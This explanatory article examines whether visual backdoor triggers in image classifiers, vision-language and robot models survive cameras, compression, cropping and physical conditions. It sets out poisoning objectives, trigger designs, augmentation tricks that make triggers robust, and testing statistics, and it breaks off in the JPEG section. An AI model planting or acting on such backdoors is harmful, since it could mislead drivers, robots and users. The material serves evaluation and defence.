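# Do visual backdoor triggers survive image processing and the physical world?

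## What a visual backdoor is, and how an image reaches the model

A visual backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model that processes images. The model works as its users expect on ordinary images, but when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, appears, it produces an output the attacker chose in advance. Some papers call this a "trojan". Researchers have built backdoors into image classifiers since 2017, and more recently into models that answer questions about pictures, advise drivers or steer robots.

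Most studies add the trigger by editing an image file, then feed that file directly to the model. In deployed systems, a camera has usually processed and compressed the image, and software has cropped and shrunk it. If the trigger is a real object, the camera must also capture it through a lens. Any of these steps can alter the trigger, so someone judging the risk needs to know what the trigger is, who planted it and which steps lie between it and the model.

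### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on photographs they had tampered with. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on some stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on unaltered signs, against 90.0% for one trained on untampered photographs, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but few buyers would take that for sabotage.

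Gu and colleagues explain how this is possible by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that looks for the square and overrides the first when it finds it. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the architecture, so training makes one set of weights do both jobs. In one of their sign detectors, they found three groups of neurons, late in the network, that fired only when the trigger was present. The model has thus learned to detect the trigger, and there is no reason to expect that detection to tolerate changes in size, angle or sharpness that were absent from the training images.

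An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong output for an image, but it requires no tampering with training. The attacker computes a change to the input that causes the error, typically by querying the model many times or by using its gradients. A backdoor attacker has to interfere with some stage of training, but can afterwards apply a known trigger with no further computation, as the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out.

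The trigger can also be almost anything. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares its face-recognition backdoors with an earlier adversarial attack that used glasses. The adversarial glasses had to suit each wearer, whereas a backdoor can respond to a shop-bought pair on anyone's face. A clean model should mostly ignore such a trigger, though a sticker can cause some errors even without a backdoor. In one *BadNets* comparison, the clean detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on signs with the yellow square.

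### What the training minimises

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. Once poisoned examples are in the training set, the same procedure minimises two sums together. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write this for *n* clean images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and *m* poisoned images $x'_j$ that all carry the attacker's target label $y_t$:

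$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)\ +\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

The first sum trains the model to give the right answers on ordinary images, and the second trains it to give the attacker's answer on images with the trigger. The person running the training may not know that the second sum exists, because the software treats all the examples alike. For a model that outputs sentences or movements, a target sentence or movement replaces $y_t$.

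The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Wenger and colleagues compute it as *m*/(*n*+*m*), where *m* is the number of poisoned images and *n* is the number of clean ones. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, instead divides *m* by the size of the original training set. With 300 clean images and 100 added poisoned ones, the first formula gives 25% and the second 33%, but at low rates the results are nearly the same.

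Reported poisoning rates differ far more than the formulas do. Wenger and colleagues, who adapted existing models with a few hundred photographs, needed to poison 15–25% of the training data when the triggers were real objects on faces. Chen and colleagues trained a model from scratch and added around 50 poisoned images to about 600,000, which is under 0.01%. Because the training setups were so different, the two rates are weak evidence of which trigger is easier to plant.

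### Who plants the backdoor

Some attackers can only add or alter training data. Such an attacker might be an insider on a data-collection team, a crowdworker, or someone who publishes a poisoned dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes that the attacker can change the dataset at will but knows nothing about the model architecture or the loss function, and that the defender runs the training.

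Other attackers supply the finished model. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who has full control of the data, model structure and training schedule, then uploads the backdoored model to a public repository such as Hugging Face. A dishonest cloud service that trains a customer's model has less control. It can change the data and the schedule, but the customer would notice a different architecture.

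The important difference between these attackers for a trigger's survival is who controls augmentation, the random crops, flips, rotations and shifts that trainers apply to images so that a model copes with variation. A data-only attacker does not control it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) observe in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the trigger is already in the image when augmentation starts, so a crop can cut it off and weaken the attack. To address this, they repeated the pattern in all four corners.

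A model supplier can choose the training augmentation, so it can train the model to recognise the trigger after the same distortions the trigger will undergo in use. Results obtained this way do not apply to an attacker who only added some images to a dataset.

Neither attacker normally controls the inference pipeline, which is everything a deployed system does to an image before and during prediction. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the attacker lacks this control in all three scenarios. Even someone who buys a poisoned model can resize or filter images before they reach it.

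### Dirty labels and clean labels

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images carry wrong labels, such as a picture of a dog with the trigger on it labeled "bird". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, describes this as the simplest method and often the easiest to catch. Turner and colleagues tried a crude check on 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. They trained a classifier on a small trusted set, ranked the images by how badly their labels matched its predictions, and found about 20 of the poisoned images among the worst 300. Making the trigger invisible does not hide the mismatch between an image and its label.

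A clean-label attack uses only images whose labels look right to a person. Stamping a trigger on real pictures of birds does little, because the model can recognise the bird without learning the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried it with 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. They then altered the images slightly before adding the trigger, either by blending them towards another class with an image generator or by adding adversarial noise. This made the bird harder to recognise, so the trigger became the easier cue to learn.

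*Narcissus* (2022) later showed a clean-label attack that poisoned 0.05% of the training set and required knowledge only of examples from the target class. In a survey first released before *Narcissus*, Li and colleagues judged clean-label attacks stealthier but usually less effective.

### Trigger families

A patch is a small pattern that covers part of the image, like the yellow square or a few white pixels in a corner. A blended image spreads faintly over the whole frame. Chen and colleagues mix a picture *k*, in one case Hello Kitty, into an image *x* as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where α sets how strongly *k* shows.

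*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as the trigger. It bends each image along one fixed, smooth distortion field, which shifts existing pixels by amounts that people seldom notice and adds no new content. The attack assumes total control of training, during which the attacker also shows the model other warps with correct labels so that it responds only to the chosen warp.

Sample-specific triggers are hidden patterns that differ from image to image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) use a neural network to hide the same short text string in each image as faint noise that varies with the image. The victim's model learns to respond to the string during standard training.

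A reflection trigger imitates the reflection in a photograph taken through glass. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) use a filter to dim, blur or double a second picture, then add it to the first. Doubling mimics the ghost image that thick glass produces.

An object trigger is a recognisable object, such as sunglasses or a bandana. It can also be a feature that some images already contain. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a backdoor triggered by green cars, so nobody has to edit the image or add an object to the scene.

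### From the scene to the model

The camera first receives light from the scene. The lighting, an object's surface and the viewing angle all affect how the object looks. The lens then focuses objects at some distances more sharply than others.

A camera sensor measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, half the pixels record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue (*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling*, 2025). The camera then estimates the two missing colour values at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. These estimates may alter a trigger made of fine coloured detail.

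Demosaicing is one job of the image signal processor (ISP), the part of the camera that turns raw sensor readings into a viewable picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes a conventional sequence in which the camera demosaics the image, reduces noise, balances the colours for the lighting, converts them to a standard colour space and compresses the brightness range to what a screen can show. The order and any additional steps vary between cameras.

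In *FreqAdapt*, Li and Li (2026) place noise reduction later and include sharpening. They warn that demosaicing can blur fine patterns, brightness compression loses detail in shadows and highlights, and heavy sharpening creates halos around edges.

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) created patterns that fooled a classifier 92% of the time when images passed through the camera ISP they targeted, while the same classifier still worked behind other ISPs. These patterns were adversarial examples, small perturbations tuned to a particular pipeline, and were much finer than a trigger such as a yellow square. For faint triggers, though, the result is a good reason not to assume that success with one camera carries over to another. ISP makers also tend to keep their hardware's workings secret, so a tester may have to use the actual camera.

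The camera or a later program then compresses the picture, often as a JPEG. Compression commonly stores colour at a coarser resolution than brightness.

Next, software resizes the picture to fit the model, sometimes after cropping the edges or adding blank borders to get the right shape. Wenger and colleagues took their photographs with a 12-megapixel phone camera and shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels in all. At that size, a small sticker may cover only a handful of pixels.

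In the last step before recognition, a part of the model called the encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers that represent what is in the image. Older classifiers slide small filters across the whole image. Many newer encoders first cut it into square tiles and convert each tile into its own list of numbers. The literature also calls these tiles patches, but they are unrelated to patch triggers. A trigger may sit inside one tile or span several, depending on the crop.

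In a classifier, a final layer turns the encoder's output into a label. A vision-language model (VLM) instead passes that output to a language model along with the user's text and answers in words, so an attacker can aim to make it give a false description or insert a phrase. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, built backdoors of this kind without direct access to the models' original training data.

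A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs robot movements. The robot takes new images as it moves, so the trigger's apparent size, angle and position change during a single task.

### Where the trigger enters

A digital trigger is added to an image file after the lens, sensor and ISP have produced the image, so they don't affect the trigger. It still has to survive any later compression, cropping and resizing, but many experiments skip even those steps. For example, when Li and colleagues tested hidden patterns, the comparison patch was a 20-by-20-pixel square on images already at the model's input size of 224 by 224.

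Wenger and colleagues object that digital attacks rely on a strong assumption, namely that the attacker can access the image pipeline while the system is running. This objection is fair for a door camera or a car, but weaker for a service that accepts uploaded pictures, because an attacker can send it an edited file.

An object edited into an image is added at the same stage as any other digital trigger. It may look like a real pair of glasses, but the scene's lighting and the camera's optics have not affected it.

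A physical trigger enters at the beginning and goes through every step, and the attacker needs no access to the computer. Some families of triggers suit physical attacks better than others. Anyone can wear glasses, but Chen and colleagues concede that blending a picture into the entire image may not be feasible in a real attack. A pattern designed on a computer becomes a physical trigger when someone prints it or shows it on a screen and a camera photographs it.

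The trigger in the training data can be a different kind from the one that later activates the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face-recognition models with photos that had sunglasses and bandanas edited in, and people wearing real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor.

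## Setting up a test and reading its result

A test begins with a written claim, because "the trigger works" can mean several things. A usable claim specifies the trigger, the model, the processing between camera and model, the viewing conditions, the behaviour that counts as success and how often it must occur. For example, a tester might claim that when a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres away holds a red balloon in daylight, a driving assistant recommends sudden acceleration in at least 80% of photographs from a particular camera. Writing the claim before seeing results stops the tester from later lowering the threshold or dropping unfavourable photographs.

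Researchers should also state in the claim what system produces the behaviour. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a study of backdoors in robot-control models, includes a demonstration on a real robot arm. The researchers state that they scripted the arm's movements, and no backdoored model controlled it. The demonstration shows what the behaviour would look like, but it is not evidence that a trigger can cause it.

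### Four levels of evidence

The test has to be able to support the claim. It helps to sort tests into four levels by what the model receives as input.

| Level | Input to the model | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited image | Test images with the trigger added by the same tool that made the training images | The model has learned the trigger as that tool draws it |
| 2. Edited image, then transformed | The same images after cropping, compression, blurring, or printing and re-photographing | The trigger survives those steps at those strengths |
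| 3. Photograph | Pictures of a real object, print or light effect in a scene | The trigger survives that camera in those conditions |
| 4. Closed loop | The live camera feed of a vehicle or robot that acts on the model's output | The trigger changes what the machine does |

Large tests usually use edited images because these take little work to produce. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used the same image generator to add objects such as balloons and traffic cones to their training pictures and their 1,000 test pictures. A model could do well on such a test by recognising something peculiar to the generator's balloons, such as their usual size or a smudge around the edge.

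*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that success at one level does not carry over to the next. It compares triggers on a dog-breed classifier. A black-and-white grid succeeded on 99.6% of edited images, but when the researchers printed such images and photographed the prints, it succeeded on none. A red flower drawn in by an image generator succeeded on 95.7% of edited images and 97.6% of photographed prints. In 100 photographs of scenes with a real red flower, however, the success rate was 65%. A print preserves the generated flower, but real flowers vary in ways that may not have appeared in the generated images used to train the model.

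Wenger and colleagues found that real sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as triggers as edited-in ones. Because a physical trigger doesn't always work less well, the tester has to measure the gap for each trigger.

Tests on photographs still leave out what happens after the model processes a single frame, when a car tracks objects over many frames, plans and brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied this using adversarial examples, printed patterns that hide stop signs from a detector without a backdoor. The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71% of frames on average. The team then put detection rates measured on a real road into a driving simulator and ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds. The simulated car never ran the stop sign, because near the sign the detector still found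 it often enough for the car's tracking software to register it in time for the car to brake. A backdoor could show the same gap between hiding a sign in most frames and making the car run it.

A backdoor's per-frame success rate could understate or overstate how often it changes what the car does. One successful frame may be enough if the car acts immediately on a single command to accelerate, but software that requires the same output over several frames may filter out an occasional success.

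Backdoors in robots also need to be tested on real robots. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a visual backdoor meant to freeze a robot arm succeeded 94% of the time in simulation but in 20% of 200 trials on a real arm. The move to a real arm may explain only part of the drop, because the tasks also differed and the trigger changed from a red dot in simulation to a blue cube on the table.

### What to count

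The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Abad and colleagues write it as follows, for *N* triggered images $x'_i$, a backdoored model *F* and a target label $y_t$:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[F(x'_i)=y_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The tester should leave out images that already belong to the target class, since the model would assign them to that class even without a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues report 10% attack success for face-recognition models with no backdoor, as one would expect if a tenth of the test photographs showed the target person.

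Counting successful attacks is harder when the model answers in sentences. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the attack changes the normal answer, "Slow down to keep a safe distance from the traffic cone", to "Brake suddenly". A scoring rule that accepted any mention of braking or slowing would count both as successes. The tester should choose the scoring rule before the test and, ideally, have someone score the answers without knowing which images contain the trigger.

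The false activation rate is the same calculation on inputs without the trigger. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task on those inputs, and Abad and colleagues track how far it falls below that of a clean model. Both measures are necessary because a broken model can have a high attack success rate. In the photographed-print test on dog breeds, Nguyen and Tran's warp trigger had a 76% attack success rate and appeared to be the only older method to survive printing. But the same model identified only 33% of the dogs correctly without the trigger, so the trigger may have had little to do with the 76%.

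### Why a clean model must see the trigger too

A clean driving model may slow down for a traffic cone, as a careful driver would. If a tester puts a cone in the road and a backdoored model brakes, the backdoor is therefore only one possible explanation. To find out whether the backdoor caused the braking, the tester has to show the cone to a clean model too. Photographs without a cone are not enough, because they don't show how a clean model reacts to one.

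Ni and colleagues did not report how a clean model responds to the same triggers. Their backdoored model braked suddenly on 89.3% of images with a cone edited in and 3.7% of images without one, but a clean model might also have braked for some of the cones. Accelerating towards a pedestrian with a balloon is stronger evidence of a backdoor, since a clean model has little reason to do that, though a control would still be worth running.

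The stop-sign study shows how much a missing control can distort a result. The 71% average covers nine distance bands out to 45 metres, but beyond about 20 metres the detector could not find even an ordinary stop sign. The same calculation gives the ordinary sign a "success" rate of about 66%, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points to the average, mostly within the last metre or so of the measured approach.

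A clean control should also be trained on the same examples as the backdoored model, with the poisoned ones left out. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, instead uses the original models before any further training. The original LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models, complied with harmful requests 35.6% of the time. After training with a small patch as the trigger, it complied 32.3% of the time with the patch and 26.1% without it. The rate with the patch is below the original model's, but could look like a modest success if reported alone. The further training also raised the model's image-captioning score from 106 to about 126, so it changed more than the response to a trigger.

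With both models and both kinds of input, the tester can subtract ordinary reactions to the trigger:

$$\text{effect}=(B_{\text{trigger}}-B_{\text{none}})-(C_{\text{trigger}}-C_{\text{none}})$$

Here *B* is how often the backdoored model produces the behaviour and *C* is how often the clean one does. Suppose the backdoored model brakes for 89% of cones and 4% of empty roads, while the clean model brakes for 40% and 3%. The backdoor's effect is then 85 minus 37, or 48 percentage points. (The clean model's figures are invented.)

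The second control is a look-alike, an object that resembles the trigger but is not meant to activate the backdoor. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses three look-alikes for each trigger. Each differs from the trigger in size, colour or shape, or is a different item worn in the same place, such as a headband instead of a hat. The paper acknowledges that no small set can represent everything that resembles a trigger.

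Objects that resemble a trigger can also activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 common accessories and found that more than half activated their bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor seemed much more specific, since only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. But three people in the clean training photographs wore eyeglasses, and when the researchers retrained without those people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. How specific a trigger is therefore depends partly on what the clean training images contain, so a result for one dataset may not hold for another.

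### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a small test is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it may plausibly be. The Wilson interval suits this job. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in *n* trials, NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives its limits as:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

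For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Ni and colleagues reported 92% success in 100 photographs of people with balloons, which gives an interval of about 85% to 96%. The same 92% from 25 photographs would give 75% to 98%. Twenty successes in 20 trials give 84% to 100%, so a trigger that worked every time in the test could still fail about one time in six.

The more familiar textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable here. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model evaluations, advises against intervals of this type with fewer than a few hundred data points, and physical tests seldom have that many.

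If a tester sees no false activations in 59 independent trials, the true rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. When there are no activations, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/*n*. If there is one activation, the tester needs 93 trials to support the same claim, and has to choose that number beforehand rather than continue until the result looks acceptable.

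Even a 5% upper limit on the activation rate is weak assurance for a car that encounters thousands of scenes a day. Lowering that limit below 1% takes 299 trials without an activation.

Closed-loop tests tend to be small because each trial takes time and someone has to reset the scene. *TrapVLA* (2026), which tests text triggers on a real robot, runs 30 trials in each of five conditions, one of them without a trigger. Thirty successes in 30 trials would put the lower limit on the true success rate at about 89%, enough to show that an attack usually works. A sample this small is much less useful for ruling out an attack. In the stop-sign study, none of the 30 simulated drives per attack produced a violation, but that result is still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 10%.

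### Why video frames are not separate trials

All these calculations assume independent trials. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 600 frames in a 20-second drive, but they all show the same trigger on the same road in the same light. If the backdoor works in one frame, it will probably work in the next, so treating the frames as 600 independent trials makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

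*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case: if the items in a group always agree, the whole group counts as a single observation. For less extreme cases, statisticians estimate an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number per drive and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same drive. Five drives of 400 frames each give 2,000 frames, but with a correlation of 0.5 these are equivalent to only about ten independent trials.

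One remedy is to count each drive once. The tester chooses an outcome, such as whether the assistant recommended accelerating before the car came within 10 metres of the pedestrian, and records yes or no for each drive. To keep the frame-level data, the tester can resample whole drives instead. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for 6,019 frames from 150 scenes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the frames in each, recalculates the result and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Ni and colleagues took their 1,000 large-scale test images from the same dataset, so those images may amount to considerably fewer than 1,000 independent trials.

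Resampling is also unreliable with only a handful of drives, and no formula can substitute for more of them. Adding drives on a different day, on a different road or with a different person holding the trigger will help, while more footage of the same approach will not help much.

### A compact test matrix

Testers who plant the backdoor themselves, in a model that stays in a closed setting, know the trigger and can vary its surroundings systematically. They should train several backdoored and several clean models, because training is partly random. Abad and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and Wenger and colleagues averaged their results over ten target labels.

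The values below suit a roadside object and are only illustrative. Each row has a baseline and two variations.

| Factor | Baseline | Variations | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation and strength | The deployed system's normal resizing and compression | Moderate and heavy JPEG compression | Exact software settings and order of steps |
| Distance | 10 m | 20 m, 40 m | Trigger's width in pixels when it reaches the model |
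| Angle | Facing the camera | Turned 30°, turned 60° | Whether anything hides part of the trigger |
| Light | Overcast day | Low sun, night with headlights | Exposure and camera settings |
| Background | Empty road | Parked cars, busy street | Other objects of similar colour or shape |

Cropping, blur and noise can replace or join compression in the first row. Wenger and colleagues raised each distortion in steps, for example adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 60, and plotted attack success beside accuracy on images without the trigger. Such a plot shows whether a distortion defeats the trigger while the model is still accurate, or only once the model is too inaccurate to use. The tester can apply these distortions to existing photographs, which takes little effort and allows a direct comparison of the same scene before and after. Testing distance, angle, light and background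 requires new photographs.

Testing every combination would take 243 settings, or 14,337 trials at 59 per setting. Changing one factor at a time from the baseline takes 11 settings and 649 trials. The tester can then add a few combinations that seem likely to interact, such as distance and compression, since a distant trigger already shows little detail and compression removes more. For every setting, the tester needs photographs with the trigger, with a look-alike and with neither, and should run all of them through both the backdoored and the clean models.

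At 59 trials, an attack success rate near 50% still has a margin of about 12 points either way, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. A statistical model of the whole matrix can use the data more efficiently. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models that separate different sources of variation in test results. Such a model could estimate the effect of distance while allowing some roads to be harder than others. The report should still give the result for each setting, since an average over distances can hide what happens in the few metres that determine whether a car stops.

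It makes sense to start at the lowest level and work up. If the trigger fails on images edited the same way as the training images, the model never learned the backdoor, and testing with photographs can't show whether the trigger survives. A closed-loop test comes last, on a private track or with a fenced-off robot, and with a person ready to stop the machine.

### When the trigger is unknown

An auditor who receives a finished model may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. The auditor then can't measure an attack success rate, because they can't tell which inputs contain the trigger. They can only try candidate triggers and look for unexpected changes in output.

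Candidate triggers can come from the places where the system will operate and from its training data, if the supplier will share it. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that ordinary photographs contain potential triggers beside the labelled objects. An attacker could relabel every table with a pencil on it as a chair, and the pencil would become the trigger. The paper came with a tool that searches image collections for such objects, and an auditor could use the same idea to list candidates and check for odd labels.

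Screening needs few photographs per candidate, provided the trigger is strong. Five independent photographs have only a 3% chance of missing a trigger that works half the time. If the trigger works only a fifth of the time, it takes 14 photographs to get the chance of a miss below 5%. A backdoor is also easier to find when objects similar to its trigger set it off. The bandana backdoor responded to many hats and headbands, so a search through common accessories could have found it without the right bandana. Wenger and colleagues showed that an attacker can reduce these responses by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data.

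Testing many candidates produces false alarms. With 200 harmless objects and a 5% significance threshold, about ten will look suspicious by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction for this problem. The correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest, then tests the strongest against a threshold of 0.05 divided by 200, the next against 0.05 divided by 199, and so on until a result misses its threshold. The auditor should photograph any candidate that met its threshold again in new scenes.

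The auditor also lacks a backdoor-free version of the same model for comparison. An earlier version or another supplier's model can show whether a reaction is unusual, but the two models may differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If no candidate trigger produces a suspicious reaction, the result applies only to the objects and conditions tested. Detection methods that examine the model's weights or internal activity try to search more widely, but they make their own assumptions about what a trigger looks like.

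## Resizing, cropping and compression in image classifiers

Software between the camera and the model can damage a trigger. Cropping, padding and flipping move it. Compression, blur and noise change its appearance, and resizing does both. A person would still recognise a small grey square after any of these steps, but the model may not, because it has learned only what it needed to pick out the square in its training images, which may include the square's exact position.

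Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The small image size reduces the computing needed for experiments but exaggerates some effects, since a shift of 3 pixels is nearly a tenth of the picture's width.

### Moving a trigger by three pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the images. The attack succeeded on 100% of test images with the square in the same corner. When they moved the square by 2 or 3 pixels, the success rate dropped below 50%.

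They then kept the square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which started at 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Darkening the pixels sharply lowered the success rate, but brightening them did not lower it. Since the brighter square also differed from the one in training, the model probably responds to strong contrast rather than to an exact shade.

An attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned training images. In one experiment by Turner and colleagues, the training trigger changed pixels by only 16 levels. Wherever this faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, a full-strength version worked essentially 100% of the time. Testing the trigger only at its training strength can therefore underestimate the attack.

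Both classifiers slide the same small filters over the whole image, so a filter that responds to the square in the corner also responds to it 3 pixels away. Position still matters so much because later layers combine these responses over larger areas and can learn to count them only when they come from the corner. Nothing in the training discouraged this. The team randomly shifted images, by padding and cropping them, only before adding the trigger, so the square never moved.

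Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a model's output, fit this explanation. These pixels were mainly in the square when it was in its usual place, but mainly in the animal or vehicle after the team shrank and shifted the image.

### Flipping or shrinking the input as a defence

A defender can move a trigger without knowing what it is by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tried a left-right flip and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and restores its size with black borders of random width. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for one of their two classifiers.

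| Trigger | Training | No change | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | Ordinary | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Solid square | With transformed triggers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Square at 20% strength | Ordinary | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Square at 20% strength | With transformed triggers | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Symmetrical clean-label trigger | Ordinary | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
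| Symmetrical clean-label trigger | With transformed triggers | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

Shrinking images by 4 pixels stopped nearly all the ordinary attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92% to 88%. Flipping them lowered accuracy by only about one point, but it had no effect on Turner and colleagues' symmetrical trigger, which looks the same in a mirror.

A trigger that covers the whole image can also depend on alignment. The team tested a faint full-frame pattern computed to disturb a classifier. Its success rate fell from 100% to 3.6% after a flip and to 12.4% after shrinking by 4 pixels.

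The rows for transformed triggers show why this defence is weak against an attacker who expects it. The attacker applies random flips and shrinking to the poisoned images during training. In the notation used earlier for poisoned training, the loss averages over these transformations *T*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,T(x'_j),y_t)\right]$$

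The model now has to give the target label wherever the trigger lands, so detecting it in only one corner no longer minimises the loss. For the results in the table, the team transformed the clean training images too, because the black borders could otherwise have become a trigger themselves.

The backdoor resists shrinking only within the range used in training. These models were trained on images shrunk by up to 4 pixels, and the attack's success rate fell steeply when a defender shrank images further. An attacker can train for a wider range, but the clean-label attack, which poisoned fewer images, grew weaker as the range increased.

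A model supplier can vary the transformations each time an image appears in training. An attacker who only contributes data could transform each poisoned image once before releasing it, but this experiment did not test that weaker version.

The team also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on transformed triggers gave the target label for every photograph shown, while the ordinary backdoored model gave it for none. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the study, concludes that ordinary attacks are far less effective in the physical world. A few photographs of one small square can't support so broad a claim, and the real sunglasses and bandanas that Wenger and colleagues photographed are a clear exception to it.

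### What a random crop does to a corner patch

Augmentation can disrupt a trigger in much the same way before the model has learned it. A common augmentation for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border on every side, making the image 40 by 40 pixels, then cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. The window can start at any of 9 positions along each axis, so there are 81 possible crops.

Suppose the poisoned image has a 3-by-3 patch in its bottom right corner. Along each axis, 5 of the 9 crop positions keep the full width of the patch, 2 cut off part of it and 2 remove it.

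| What happens to the patch | Number of crops out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Whole and exactly in the corner | 1 |
| Whole but moved by up to 4 pixels along each axis | 24 |
| Partly cut off | 24 |
| Missing | 32 |

The patch stays whole in 25 of the 81 crops, or 31%. If the trainer also flips half the images, the patch ends up whole in its original corner in only 1 in 162 cases.

Cropping the poisoned training images has two opposite effects. Many of the images lose their trigger but keep the attacker's label, which weakens the link between trigger and label. But the crops that keep the patch show it in 25 different places, so a model that does learn the trigger may tolerate small shifts. Li and colleagues' square did not vary in position during training, so a square that goes through ordinary augmentation might be less sensitive to position than theirs was.

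Turner and colleagues avoided the cropping problem by putting a copy of the trigger pattern in each corner of the image. With the 4-pixel border, every crop keeps at least one copy whole. Exactly one copy stays whole in 64 of the 81 possible crops, two do in 16, and all four do in the centred crop. They also mirrored the copies, so a left-right flip leaves the overall pattern unchanged.

They tested this with random flips and a milder 2-pixel crop, using "frog" as the target class. Without augmentation, a trigger in one corner worked about as well as one in all four corners. With augmentation, the one-corner trigger became essentially useless, while the four-corner trigger worked better than before. They suggest that augmentation makes the ordinary classification task harder, so the model relies more on the trigger. The attack was clean-label, so a one-corner trigger might work better in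 a dirty-label attack.

### What JPEG keeps and discards

JPEG compression leaves a trigger where it is but can remove the detail that makes it recognisable. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequered pattern. For a block with brightness *f*(*x*, *y*), the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency *u* and vertical frequency *v* is:

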